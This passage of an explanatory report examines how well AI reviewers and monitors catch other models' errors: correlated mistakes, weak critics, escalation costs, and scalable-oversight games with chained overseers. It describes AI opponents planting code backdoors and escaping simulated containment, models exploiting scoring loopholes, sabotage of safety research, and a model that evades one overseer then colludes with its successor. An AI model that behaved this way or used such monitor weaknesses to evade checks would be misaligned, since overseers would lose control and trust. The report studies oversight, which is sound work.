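Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong label makes every accurate model look wrong. Hossain and colleagues added random errors to the labels and found that the correlation barely changed. But they tested smaller models that made many more mistakes of their own, so the check is less reassuring for the frontier models.

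Highly accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. One such measure is error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, their error consistency is 0.5.

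In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability that each model gives to each option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. It notes one possible benign explanation, that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and more accurate models tend to choose them.

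Models also graded similar models more generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers as right or wrong without a key. Each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. So any self-preference in a model's review of its own plan may extend to plans by similar models. The evidence is correlational, though, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice answers.

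Adding reviewers helps less than their number suggests. If *n* reviewers have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

Hossain and colleagues built a panel of ten judges by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine judges from seven model families on questions about how sentences relate logically, and the panel didn't meaningfully outperform its best single member.

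Passing doubtful cases to a different kind of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised judge, even with more reasoning effort. Running the same reviewer repeatedly is even less promising. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, check each proof up to 16 times with little reasoning and took the majority verdict on each step. This barely improved on a single check, whereas one check with more reasoning did much better. They suggest that checking a proof is sequential, so a reviewer gains more from thinking longer about each step. A majority vote also can't correct an error that the model makes almost every time.

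### Can a weaker outsider beat a stronger relative?

If models in the same family share mistakes, a weaker model from another family might review better than a stronger one from the author's own family. None of these studies compared two such reviewers on the same author's work. Lu and colleagues come closest. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, comparing reviews of a model's own answers, of answers from other models in its family, and of answers from other families. Reviews across families improved accuracy the most and self-reviews the least. The more an author's solutions resembled the reviewer's own, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted.

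The advantage of reviewing across families may come partly from differences in the authors' ability. Qwen3 models were among the best at solving the problems, so a Qwen3 model reviewing its own family was checking strong authors, whose errors were subtle. When it reviewed other families, some of the authors were weaker, such as the Llama models. Strong reasoning models had also often checked their own answers before the review. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their solutions, which left less for another Qwen3 model to find, while Llama 3 models did so in only 1% to 2%.

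The RewardBench figures allow a rough comparison of reviewers for a fixed author. The three Gemini models in the study were right 87% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.40. Five small open models from outside the Gemini family, four of them from developers other than Google, were right 66% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier models. Suppose a Gemini model is the author, and the reviewer flags an answer whenever the reviewer would have chosen the other one. The formula for shared errors then gives these estimates.

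| Reviewer | Author's errors caught | Correct answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Gemini model | 52% | 92% | 93% |
| Small open model from outside the Gemini family | 57% | 67% | 91% |

If the Gemini models' errors were independent, the Gemini reviewer would catch 87% of the author's errors. The models share so many mistakes that the weaker, unrelated reviewer catches slightly more than the Gemini reviewer does. But the unrelated reviewer also rejects a third of the correct answers, and the answers it accepts are slightly less reliable. Its errors have a low correlation with the author's partly because it makes many unrelated mistakes, so low correlation alone doesn't make a model a good reviewer.

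These estimates average over several models and involve a choice between two responses. They may not hold for a research plan, where the reviewer has to find the flaw and the author's reasoning may mislead it. They also compare the outsider with a relative about as capable as the author, and a stronger relative would probably catch more.

An outsider can also work alongside strong reviewers. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six frontier ones, the accuracy of the majority vote on RewardBench rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without the other models. On a test of response safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for those three models. The frontier models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones on that test, so adding the small models' votes did less harm, and it helped more that they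 made different mistakes.

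## When is a cheaper reviewer good enough?

A cheaper reviewer is good enough when it advises an author that can use partial criticism and ignore bad advice, or when a missed flaw would cost less than a better review. Several studies find that a small model advises a large one nearly as well as a large model would. But most of them used short tasks, such as puzzles, schedules and exam questions, and measured whether the author's answer improved. There is much less evidence that small reviewers can decide whether a research plan should go ahead.

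### Small critics and large authors

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) used one model to write a draft, a second to criticise it and a third to revise it. They varied the size of one model at a time, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and kept the other two at 32 billion. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-performing sizes for each job.

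| Task | Writing the draft | Criticising it | Revising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |

The critic's size mattered least on every task, including a fifth task, story completion. But having a critic still helped. In scheduling, even the smallest critic added about 10 points compared with revising without a critique.

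Small critics might find the same flaws as large ones, or the reviser might fail to use the better critiques. The researchers graded samples of critiques by hand and found some support for both explanations. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's comments and 70% of the largest's contained no misleading advice. The large critic's main advantage was that it found more errors, but the reviser didn't always act on them.

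In one schedule, a meeting with Ronald lasted 60 minutes instead of the required 75, and a meeting with Nancy began 25 minutes before she was available. The small critic reported only the first error, while the large one reported both. The small critic's comment got four out of five for quality, but a schedule with any broken constraint scores zero, so the error it missed was just as fatal as the one it caught. That may be why critic size mattered more in scheduling than in the other four tasks. Scheduling is also the task most like a research plan, so the claim that critic size hardly matters is least true for the kind of work where a small critic would be most useful.

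The tasks were also fairly easy. Yang and colleagues left out schedules with more than five people and puzzles with more than ten cells, because even their largest model struggled with the hardest cases. A large critic may have a bigger advantage on work that is difficult for it.

Bad advice did little harm when the reviser was strong. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the smallest model made a draft worse by revising it. In 41 of them, the critique wasn't misleading, but the model spoiled parts that had been correct. In the other nine, it followed misleading advice that the largest model ignored when given the same draft and critique. When a reviewer decides whether a plan goes ahead, there is no reviser to ignore its mistakes, so if it wrongly approves the tutoring plan, the council runs the study.

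### What a weak critic adds

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a weak overseer can help without solving or judging a problem, by giving the author model a useful direction, such as a reminder to check a missing condition. In a test on AIME, an American mathematics competition, the critic had 1.7 billion parameters and solved 40% of the problems by itself. With its critiques, an author model with 8 billion parameters improved from 71.67% to 75%.

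The test had only 60 problems, and the author solved 45 with the critic, up from 43 without it. When the author had two or four attempts at each problem, and any correct attempt counted, it solved 49 problems with or without the critic. The experiment also didn't have the author revise its answers without a critique, so the two extra correct answers could have come from revision alone.

The gain was much larger on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. A 3.8-billion-parameter critic raised a 14-billion-parameter author's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. With four attempts, the author scored 72.3% without critiques and 84.6% with them. But it still scored 83.0% when the researchers gave it a critique written for another of its answers to the same question. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the critic finding what was wrong with each particular answer.

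On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the author model's score with four attempts rose from 74.8% to 77.3% with fresh critiques but fell to 72.2% with reused ones. It fell to 68.2% when the researchers chose, where available, critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. General reminders seem to be enough to help a model follow instructions, but on harder questions the critique has to be right.

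For the tutoring plan, the reminder "check how the schools entered each group" might be enough. An author that knows volunteers tend to differ from other people could use it to find the flaw, even if the critic doesn't understand selection bias. But a critic that gives the same reminder about every plan doesn't indicate which plans are flawed.

### Small models trained to review

Training can make a small model a better judge of a large model's work, but the large model may gain little from it. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic in two stages, first rewarding correct verdicts and then also rewarding critiques that led the author model to a correct answer. Critics rewarded only for the author model's results became either too reluctant or too eager to ask for changes.

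The trained critic raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 45.7% to 58.4% when the model writing the answers was the same size as the critic. The gains were much smaller when that model had 72 billion parameters.

| Test | Author alone | With the 7B critic | Critic's verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 79.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 21.4% | 23.5% | 46.6% |

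On MATH-500, a critic that accepted every answer would be right 79.1% of the time. The trained critic was right 89.2% of the time, so it must have caught at least 48% of the wrong answers. But the author's accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, a net correction of about 6% of its errors. Catching an error evidently takes a different skill from helping a strong author correct it.

The critic's verdicts were much worse on TheoremQA, where the author was usually wrong. The figures imply that the critic caught between 32% and 59% of the wrong answers, depending on how many correct ones it accepted. Rejecting every answer would have given the right verdict 78.6% of the time. A small reviewer that works well on familiar problems may therefore fail on the ones where the author most needs checking.

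*Critique-RL* used questions with known answers, whereas *ProReviewer* tested its models on errors planted in whole papers. Its trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 27%, slightly above the 21% for the best system built on a 397-billion-parameter model, but the two also followed different procedures.

The *ProReviewer* procedure keeps a log of the paper's claims and marks each one as unverified, supported, weak or invalid. After reading a section, the model updates the log and selects what to read next. Every criticism in the final review must cite entries in the log. Another 8-billion-parameter model, with the same training stages and rewards but without this procedure, caught only 17% of the errors.

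The procedure probably helps most when a claim depends on evidence elsewhere in the paper. *ProReviewer* caught 24% of the errors planted in papers' overall findings, while the best 397-billion-parameter system caught 9%. For errors in results and conclusions, their detection rates were within three percentage points of each other. This fits evidence from Zubeldia and colleagues that a procedure for comparing the parts of a paper helps with flaws that involve more than one part.

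Making the small model work also required a large one. *ProReviewer* was trained first on recorded reviews by the 397-billion-parameter model and then with reinforcement learning. Before this training, the small model scored 0.13 out of 1 for review quality because it could rarely carry out the procedure. Afterwards it scored 0.57, compared with 0.60 for the 397-billion-parameter model using the same procedure without special training. These scores measure how useful and well supported the reviews were, so they don't show which model would catch more fatal flaws with the same procedure.

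Nor does every small specialised reviewer work, as the poor results of the one that Zubeldia and colleagues tested show.

### Size within a family and differences between families

Results from two benchmarks of models that read both text and images appear to conflict on whether model size matters. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge and criticise answers, and larger models in a family usually did better. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models flawed questions, such as a description that contradicts the image, and checked whether they pointed out the problem without being asked. Performance on this test varied much more between model families than within them.

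Both studies tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

| Gemma 3 size | *MM-CRITIC*: correct verdicts | *MM-CRITIC*: critique score out of 10 | *MMPCBench*: flaws reported unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 54.6% | 5.4 | 18.6% |
| 12 billion | 74.2% | 6.5 | 27.0% |
| 27 billion | 78.3% | 7.1 | 25.9% |

The two results are compatible, because a model can notice a problem without mentioning it. Li and colleagues read the reasoning of five models and found that they noticed flaws in 42% to 51% of the questions but reported them in only 15% to 40%. On average, a model left 46% of the flaws it noticed out of its answer. The five models differed more in what they reported than in what they noticed. Every question in *MMPCBench* was flawed, so the benchmark doesn't penalise a model for objecting too often.

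The choice of model family still matters when someone asks for a review. In *MM-CRITIC*, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family gave the right verdict 77.7% of the time, about as often as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, was the most accurate at 90.0%.

The critique scores are less reliable than the verdicts. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model scored 8.2 for its critiques and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 6.9, although their verdicts were almost equally accurate. Zeng and colleagues found that the model grading the critiques tended to give longer ones higher scores. Size is a reasonable guide when choosing between models in one family, but comparing families requires a test on the kind of work being reviewed.

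### What can replace some capability

Software can replace a capable reviewer on checks that somebody has already defined. A spreadsheet would catch the £102,000 total, and a short program could apply the NHLBI's rule about unequal dropout rates. Neither would detect that volunteering undermines the tutoring study. A tool also can't check a statement that nobody selects for checking, as the errors missed by Skepthical's number and citation modules showed.

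Narrow questions can replace part of the search for flaws. A weak reviewer might approve the tutoring plan as a whole but answer correctly when someone asks, "Could the two groups have differed before the tutoring began?" A good checklist lets a cheaper reviewer use an expert's knowledge of where studies fail. But it covers only the failures its writer expected, and the reviewer must know enough to answer its questions. More reasoning time can help too, though Ebadian and colleagues found it a poor substitute for a better model.

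Several weak reviewers can catch more flaws than one, but the result depends on how their verdicts are combined. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 40% of fatal flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound plans, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use one reviewer | 40% | 10% |
| Flag a plan if any of the three does | 78% | 27% |
| Flag a plan if at least two do | 35% | 3% |

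A majority vote lowers the catch rate here because each reviewer misses most of the flaws. The "any of the three" rule works better when reviewers miss too much, whereas a majority vote helps if they raise too many false alarms.

A more flexible method is to treat each verdict as evidence. In this example, a flag is four times as likely for a flawed plan as for a sound one (40% ÷ 10%), and an approval is two-thirds as likely (60% ÷ 90%). The odds that a plan is flawed are therefore:

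odds after review = odds before review × 4^(number of flags) × (2/3)^(number of approvals)

If 20% of plans are flawed, the odds before review are 0.25. Two flags and one approval raise the chance of a fatal flaw to 73%, one flag and two approvals raise it to 31%, and three approvals lower it to 7%. The council could then decide how high the chance must be to justify a more expensive review. If reviewers differ in quality, each would get its own multipliers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, a system that combines weak reviewers, and compares it with a majority vote and a simpler combination.

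No formula can supply knowledge that all the reviewers lack. If the three reviewers always gave the same verdict, three approvals would be no stronger evidence than one, and the chance of a fatal flaw would be 14%, not the 7% we get by treating them as independent.

### What a missed flaw costs

Suppose a plan costs $10,000 to carry out and 20 of every 100 plans are fatally flawed. A cheap reviewer that catches 40% of the flawed plans stops eight of them, and a better reviewer that catches 70% stops 14. The six extra catches save $60,000, or $600 for each plan reviewed, before subtracting the costs of review and false alarms.

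In general, the value of a reviewer per plan is:

value = *π* × *c* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *f* × *B* − *R*

Here *π* is the share of plans that are fatally flawed, *c* is the catch rate, *V* is the saving from stopping a flawed plan, *f* is the false-alarm rate, *B* is the cost of each false alarm and *R* is the cost of a review.

False alarms can cancel out the better reviewer's advantage of $600 per plan. Suppose it wrongly flags 20% of sound plans and the cheap reviewer flags 10%, which adds eight false alarms per 100 plans. If each costs $2,000 in delay and extra checking, the advantage falls to $440 per plan. If each instead makes the organisation abandon a sound plan worth a net $10,000, the extra false alarms cost $800 per plan, and the cheap reviewer is the better choice even if the other's reviews are free.

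The better reviewer's advantage also shrinks when flaws are rare or plans are cheap to carry out. If both reviewers have the same false-alarm rate, the better one saves only $60 per plan when 2% of the $10,000 plans are flawed. When 20% are flawed but each plan costs only $100 to carry out, it saves $6, so paying $5 more per review would leave a benefit of only $1. A cheap reviewer makes sense for quick experiments that the author can easily repeat.

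A flaw can do more damage than the cost of carrying out the plan. If the tutoring study gives a misleading answer, the council might extend an ineffective programme to hundreds more schools or cancel one that works, so *V* should include the cost of that bad decision. If a later check would catch the flaw before much money was spent, *V* would be smaller.

### Escalation and the flaws nobody flags

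An organisation could try to get the benefits of both reviewers by having the cheap one read every plan and pass only suspicious ones to the strong one. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyses such an arrangement in terms of how often the cheap screener flags flawed and sound work. In the notation above:

share of plans escalated = *π* × *c* + (1 − *π*) × *f*

average cost = cost of a cheap review + share escalated × cost of a strong review

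If 20 of every 100 plans are flawed, a cheap reviewer that catches 40% of flawed plans and has a 10% false-alarm rate sends 16 plans to the strong reviewer, eight flawed and eight sound. When a strong review costs 20 times as much as a cheap one, this process costs an average of 4.2 times the price of a cheap review per plan, compared with 20 times for giving every plan a strong review.

This form of escalation removes false alarms, but the other 12 flawed plans never reach the strong reviewer, so the combined catch rate can't exceed the cheap reviewer's 40%, however good the strong reviewer is. If the strong reviewer confirms only 70% of the flawed plans it receives, the combined rate falls to 28%.

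Recovering them means sending the strong reviewer some of the plans that the cheap one accepted. Choosing those accepted with the least confidence works if the cheap reviewer is unsure when it misses something. But a reviewer that hasn't considered why schools volunteer has no reason to doubt the tutoring plan, and may accept it more confidently than a sound but complicated study.

Measured results are mixed. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) used variation in a cheap judge's repeated scores as a sign of doubt. The scores varied more on a randomly chosen mistake than on a randomly chosen correct judgment only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless signal. The researchers tried three ways of using this signal to escalate cases and recommended none.

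*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found that how well escalation from a small model to a large one works depends on the model family. In educational scoring, a small and a large Claude model together came close to the large model's accuracy while escalating only 7% of cases. With Gemini models, escalation cut costs by 81% but didn't close the accuracy gap, probably because the small model's confidence poorly predicted its errors.

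*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) proposes testing a signal against random escalation at the same cost. In the example above, the cheap reviewer accepts 84 plans, of which 12 are flawed. Escalating a random quarter of them would send the strong reviewer 21 plans, including three flawed ones on average. If a signal as weak as the variation in the cheap judge's scores worked equally well on plans, the 21 it selected would include about four flawed ones, and the strong reviewer would never see the other eight.

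Even when random checks find few flaws, they let the organisation estimate how many the cheap reviewer is missing, which it can't do from that reviewer's own confidence. If the strong reviewer finds fatal flaws in two of 21 randomly chosen plans that the cheap one accepted, then roughly one in ten accepted plans may be fatally flawed.

### Where to use the expensive model

Having a strong model review a cheap model's work may be worse than having the strong model do the work itself. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) tested 48 pairs of models on questions with known answers, comparing three ways of using a second model with asking the stronger model alone.

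| Arrangement | Cost relative to the stronger model alone | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews the weaker one's answer | 2.8 times | −3.0 points |
| Weaker model reviews the stronger one's answer | 2.6 times | −1.6 points |
| A selector chooses between answers | 1.9 times | +1.2 points |

Review was expensive because the reviewer read the whole answer and then wrote almost as much as it would have written answering alone. Even the selector achieved only a small part of the possible 7.6-point gain over the stronger model. A specialised judge called Jev gained 4.1 points for at most 21 cents per 1,000 questions. But choosing between answers is easier than finding a flaw in a single plan, and these results don't show that such a cheap judge could find one.

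Strong models seem more useful when they direct the work from the start. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), a strong manager with a weak worker completed 62% of coding tasks, compared with 60% for the strong model alone. The pair used about a fifth as much text from the strong model but more than twice as much text in total. A weak manager misdirected the worker and wasted its effort.

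*Who Plans, Who Edits?* (2026) found a similar pattern in repairing layouts for electronic circuits. Repairs succeeded in 26 of 34 runs with a strong planner and a cheap editor, and in nine of 22 when the same kinds of models swapped roles. This suggests that the expensive model should choose a study's design and a cheaper one can handle the budget, since a fatal flaw like the council's comes from the design.

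Even so, a cheap worker isn't good value on every task. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) gave $100 each to teams with the same strong adviser. The team with cheaper workers did slightly better at translating a large program into another language, but the one with stronger workers did better at making code run faster. In all three circuit-repair tasks, the cheapest way to get a working repair was a mid-priced model alone.

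## How fast does oversight weaken as the capability gap grows?

How fast oversight weakens depends at least as much on the task as on the size of the capability gap. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to expose or stop an opponent. Extrapolating from the results, they estimate that oversight of an opponent 400 rating points stronger than the overseer succeeds 51.7% of the time in one game but only 9.4% in another. The overseer in the first of these games picks one of two answers, so 51.7% is close to guessing.

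These opponents were trying to win, whereas whoever wrote the tutoring plan wasn't trying to get a bad study approved. The results therefore apply more directly to sabotage than to honest mistakes.

### What a gap of 400 points means

An Elo rating summarises how often a player wins. If the opponent's rating is *d* points above the overseer's, then:

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^(*d*/400)]

If the overseer and its opponent have equal ratings, each wins half the time. With a gap of 400 points, the overseer's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. Another 400 points multiplies the opponent's odds by ten, which leaves the overseer with about a 1% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

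Each model has a general rating and two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. The game ratings come from the model's results in each role. The 9% figure applies to a gap in game ratings, and a 400-point gap in general ratings may be a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

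### Two plateaus and a slope

Engels and colleagues propose that skill at a game rises with general ability only between two plateaus. For a model with general rating *g*:

- If *g* is below a threshold *g*₁, the model can't really do the task, and its game rating stays at a low level *L*.
- If *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂, its game rating is *L* + *m*(*g* − *g*₁), where *m* is the slope.
- If *g* is above *g*₂, the model already plays as well as possible, and its game rating stays at *L* + *m*(*g*₂ − *g*₁).

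They first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns saying one to four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Models wrote programs to play the game, and all three stages appeared. The weakest models often broke the rules, those in the middle improved steadily, and the strongest had found the winning strategy and couldn't improve.

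Detection probably plateaus at different capability levels for the two defects in the tutoring plan. Any reviewer that multiplies reliably can correct the budget, so extra capability soon stops helping. A reviewer that doesn't understand what an evaluation is for is on the lower plateau for the volunteer problem, and a small gain in general ability may not help it.

Between the plateaus, the slopes determine how quickly oversight weakens. Let *s* be the overseer's slope and *t* the opponent's. If only the opponent gains *x* points of general ability, its lead in the game grows by *t* × *x*. If both gain *x* points, the opponent's lead changes by (*t* − *s*) × *x*.

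Suppose the overseer and its opponent start evenly matched in the game, with *s* = 1 and *t* = 0.5. If only the opponent gains 200 points of general ability, it takes a 100-point lead in the game, and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%. If both gain 200 points, the overseer takes the 100-point lead, and its chance rises to 64%. With *t* = 1.5, the overseer's chance would instead fall to 36% when both gain 200 points. So a constant gap in general ability can become safer or more dangerous as models improve.

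### Four games, four rates

The table shows what the overseer does in each game, how the slopes compare, and the estimated success rate when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters has the right answer | Judges improve, debaters barely do | 51.7% |
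| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly an opponent | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a deliberate fault | Both improve, opponents faster but from a lower start | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated scenario | Both improve, overseers faster | 9.4% |

These estimates let the overseer work through intermediate models where that improves its chances.

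Debate leads mostly because of how the games are scored. A judge that picked a side at random would be right half the time, so debate's 51.7% is less than two points above chance, while random players almost never win the other games. Debate's one real advantage is that stronger debaters were hardly any better at misleading the judge, so a growing capability gap does little further damage. But the council would not want to rely on oversight for a task where it stays near chance.

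In Mafia and Wargames, the overseer gains more than its opponent from each extra point of general ability, but not enough to offset the opponent's lead at a gap of 400 points. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for tasks that favour the overseer from the start and give a stronger opponent little extra advantage. Requiring a lottery might have this effect in plan review.

In the code game, more capable models produced more working faults. But the overseer was just as likely to catch a working fault from a strong model as from a weak one. The opponent's steeper slope therefore reflects skill at programming more than at hiding faults. Failing to produce a working fault counts against the opponent, so the overseer's win rate in this game isn't the rate at which it catches faults.

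This differs from what Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics, where stronger authors' errors were harder to catch. The two results are compatible because the opponents in the code game all had to make the same kind of small, deliberate change, whereas honest authors make the mistakes they aren't skilled enough to avoid.

### How far the estimates reach beyond the data

The general ratings of the models in the study spanned 274 points, from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the tested range. They also assume that neither side reaches a plateau. Oversight will do better than estimated if opponents plateau first, and worse if overseers do. Engels and colleagues report that success falls quickly towards zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, nearly four times the range they tested.

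General ratings are also an imperfect measure of ability, since people may prefer a model's answers for their style. Engels and colleagues suggest this is why some models did worse in the counting game than their ratings would predict. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which examines how AI agents improve at video games, adds that Elo measures a player only against the others in its league, so it may be a poor basis for absolute predictions.

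The order of the four games is therefore more informative than the exact values. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could have different slopes.

### Chains of overseers

*Nested oversight* divides a large capability gap into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. In principle, people could start a chain that ends with a system far more capable than they are.

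Each step in the chain is easier than the whole, but every step has to succeed. If five independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, all five succeed only about 59% of the time. For all five to succeed 95% of the time, each would need to succeed about 99% of the time.

Adding links therefore has a benefit and a cost. Let *G* be the total gap in general ability, *n* the number of equal steps and *h* the overseer's head start, meaning its lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. If both slopes are 1:

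P(every link holds) = {1 ÷ [1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *h*)/400)]}^*n*

The table works this out for an invented gap of 800 points.

| Links | No head start | Head start of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27.0% |

With a head start of 400 points and four links, each opponent is 200 points stronger than its overseer in general ability, but the overseer still leads by 200 points in the game. The overseer wins each step 76% of the time, so the chance of winning all four is about 33%. With eight links, each step is more likely to succeed, but the extra steps lower the overall chance of success. Without a head start, every extra link is another chance to fail, so one direct check is best.

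Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when neither side has a head start, and their simulations suggest the same when the opponent has one. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches:

*n* = *G* × ln(10) ÷ 400

That is about one step for every 174 points, so a gap of 1,500 points needs roughly nine. When they applied the method to their games, the best number of steps in Mafia, Debate and Wargames rose with the gap. In the code game, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps and one step was best at larger gaps, because the opponents' steeper slope eventually outweighs their lower start.

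Even the best oversight chain often fails at the capability gaps considered, and the risk accumulates with each new chain. If a developer needs a new chain for each generation of models, each chain has a 10% chance of failing, and any failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided failure drops below half by the seventh generation.

The calculation treats the links as independent, which they may not be. Shared errors weaken a panel of reviewers because the reviewers are less likely to catch each other's misses, but they can strengthen a chain, which holds only when every link does. If all five links in the earlier example always held or failed together, the chain would hold 90% of the time instead of 59%. Dependence could also make the chain less reliable, for example if a model that got past one overseer then deliberately approved its successor.

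A more basic assumption is that a model that passes a check can be trusted as an overseer. This may not hold, since a model might write a sound tutoring plan and still judge someone else's poorly.

Some chains of supervisors also lose information on the way up. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each supervisor sees only what the previous one passes on, later supervisors can't make finer distinctions than earlier ones. Suppose a model reviews the tutoring plan and reports that the sample is large enough and the budget now adds up. A stronger model that reads only this report can't discover that the schools volunteered. The proof doesn't apply to nested oversight, where each overseer deals directly with the next model, but it would apply to people at the top who read only summaries.

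### Opponents and honest authors

Overseeing an adversarial author differs from reviewing an honest one mainly because the adversarial author wants a flawed plan to pass, and so chooses flaws that the reviewer is likely to miss. An honest author's mistakes depend on what the author doesn't know or overlooks.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of budget errors, 60% of samples that are too small and 15% of biased comparisons. If an honest author makes these mistakes equally often, the reviewer catches 55% of them. An adversarial author who knows the reviewer's weaknesses would always choose the biased comparison, and the reviewer would catch only 15%. In general, for flaws of type *i* with catch rate *c*ᵢ and frequency *w*ᵢ:

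catch rate for an honest author = sum of *w*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ

catch rate for a fully informed adversary = the smallest *c*ᵢ

Teaching this reviewer to catch every budget error would raise the first figure to 58% and leave the second at 15%. A test based on ordinary mistakes can therefore make a reviewer look much safer than it would be against sabotage. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of how review affects the flow of work, treats errors as accidents. Its proposed extension to strategic errors would link it to security games, in which a defender with limited resources randomises its checks so that an opponent can't predict them.

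Honest authors are easier to review in another way, because the reviewer can ask a question and expect a truthful answer. If the reviewer asks how schools entered the programme, the council will explain that they volunteered. But an honest mistake can be more persuasive than a deliberate one, because its author believes the plan is sound and a reviewer with the same blind spot will believe it too. A saboteur has to know what a sound study looks like and construct a broken one that resembles it, which weaker models in the code game often failed to do.

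Finding a flaw doesn't establish whether it was an honest mistake or sabotage. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well auditors could tell the two apart. Human auditors rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one 59% of the time, compared with 73% to 74% for the best models, though this difference could be due to chance.

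The games are also easier to score than research plans. Each game has a winner, and in debate the researchers know the right answer. If the council runs its study, nobody may ever find out that the result was wrong. Wargames comes closest to this problem because another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the scenario and decides who won, so the success rate also depends on that model's judgement.

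The opponents in all four games were ordinary models instructed to play that role. Engels and colleagues say that training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they couldn't do this with the proprietary ones. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested eight models that had learned in training to exploit loopholes in how their answers to mathematics problems were scored. Larger monitoring models caught more of this, and stronger exploiting models were harder to catch. Both trends agree with the general direction of the games' results. The largest monitor, with 72 billion parameters, did little better than one with 14 billion, as would be expected near an upper plateau.

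Errors can also become much harder to catch when the author is honest. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B's catch rate for wrong solutions fell from 68% to 17%. If each wrong solution counts as a match that the reviewer wins by catching it, that fall is equivalent under the Elo formula to the opponent gaining about 406 rating points. This figure can't be compared with the four games' estimates, because those start from a gap in general ability.

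### What later work adds

Two later papers cite the result but do not repeat the games. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used newer models and found that debate helped the weaker judge in three of five pairings. Canale (2026), an independent researcher, points out in the preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that most studies of how safety changes with scale compare only two to five model sizes or mix model families, and that many stop at 70 billion parameters.

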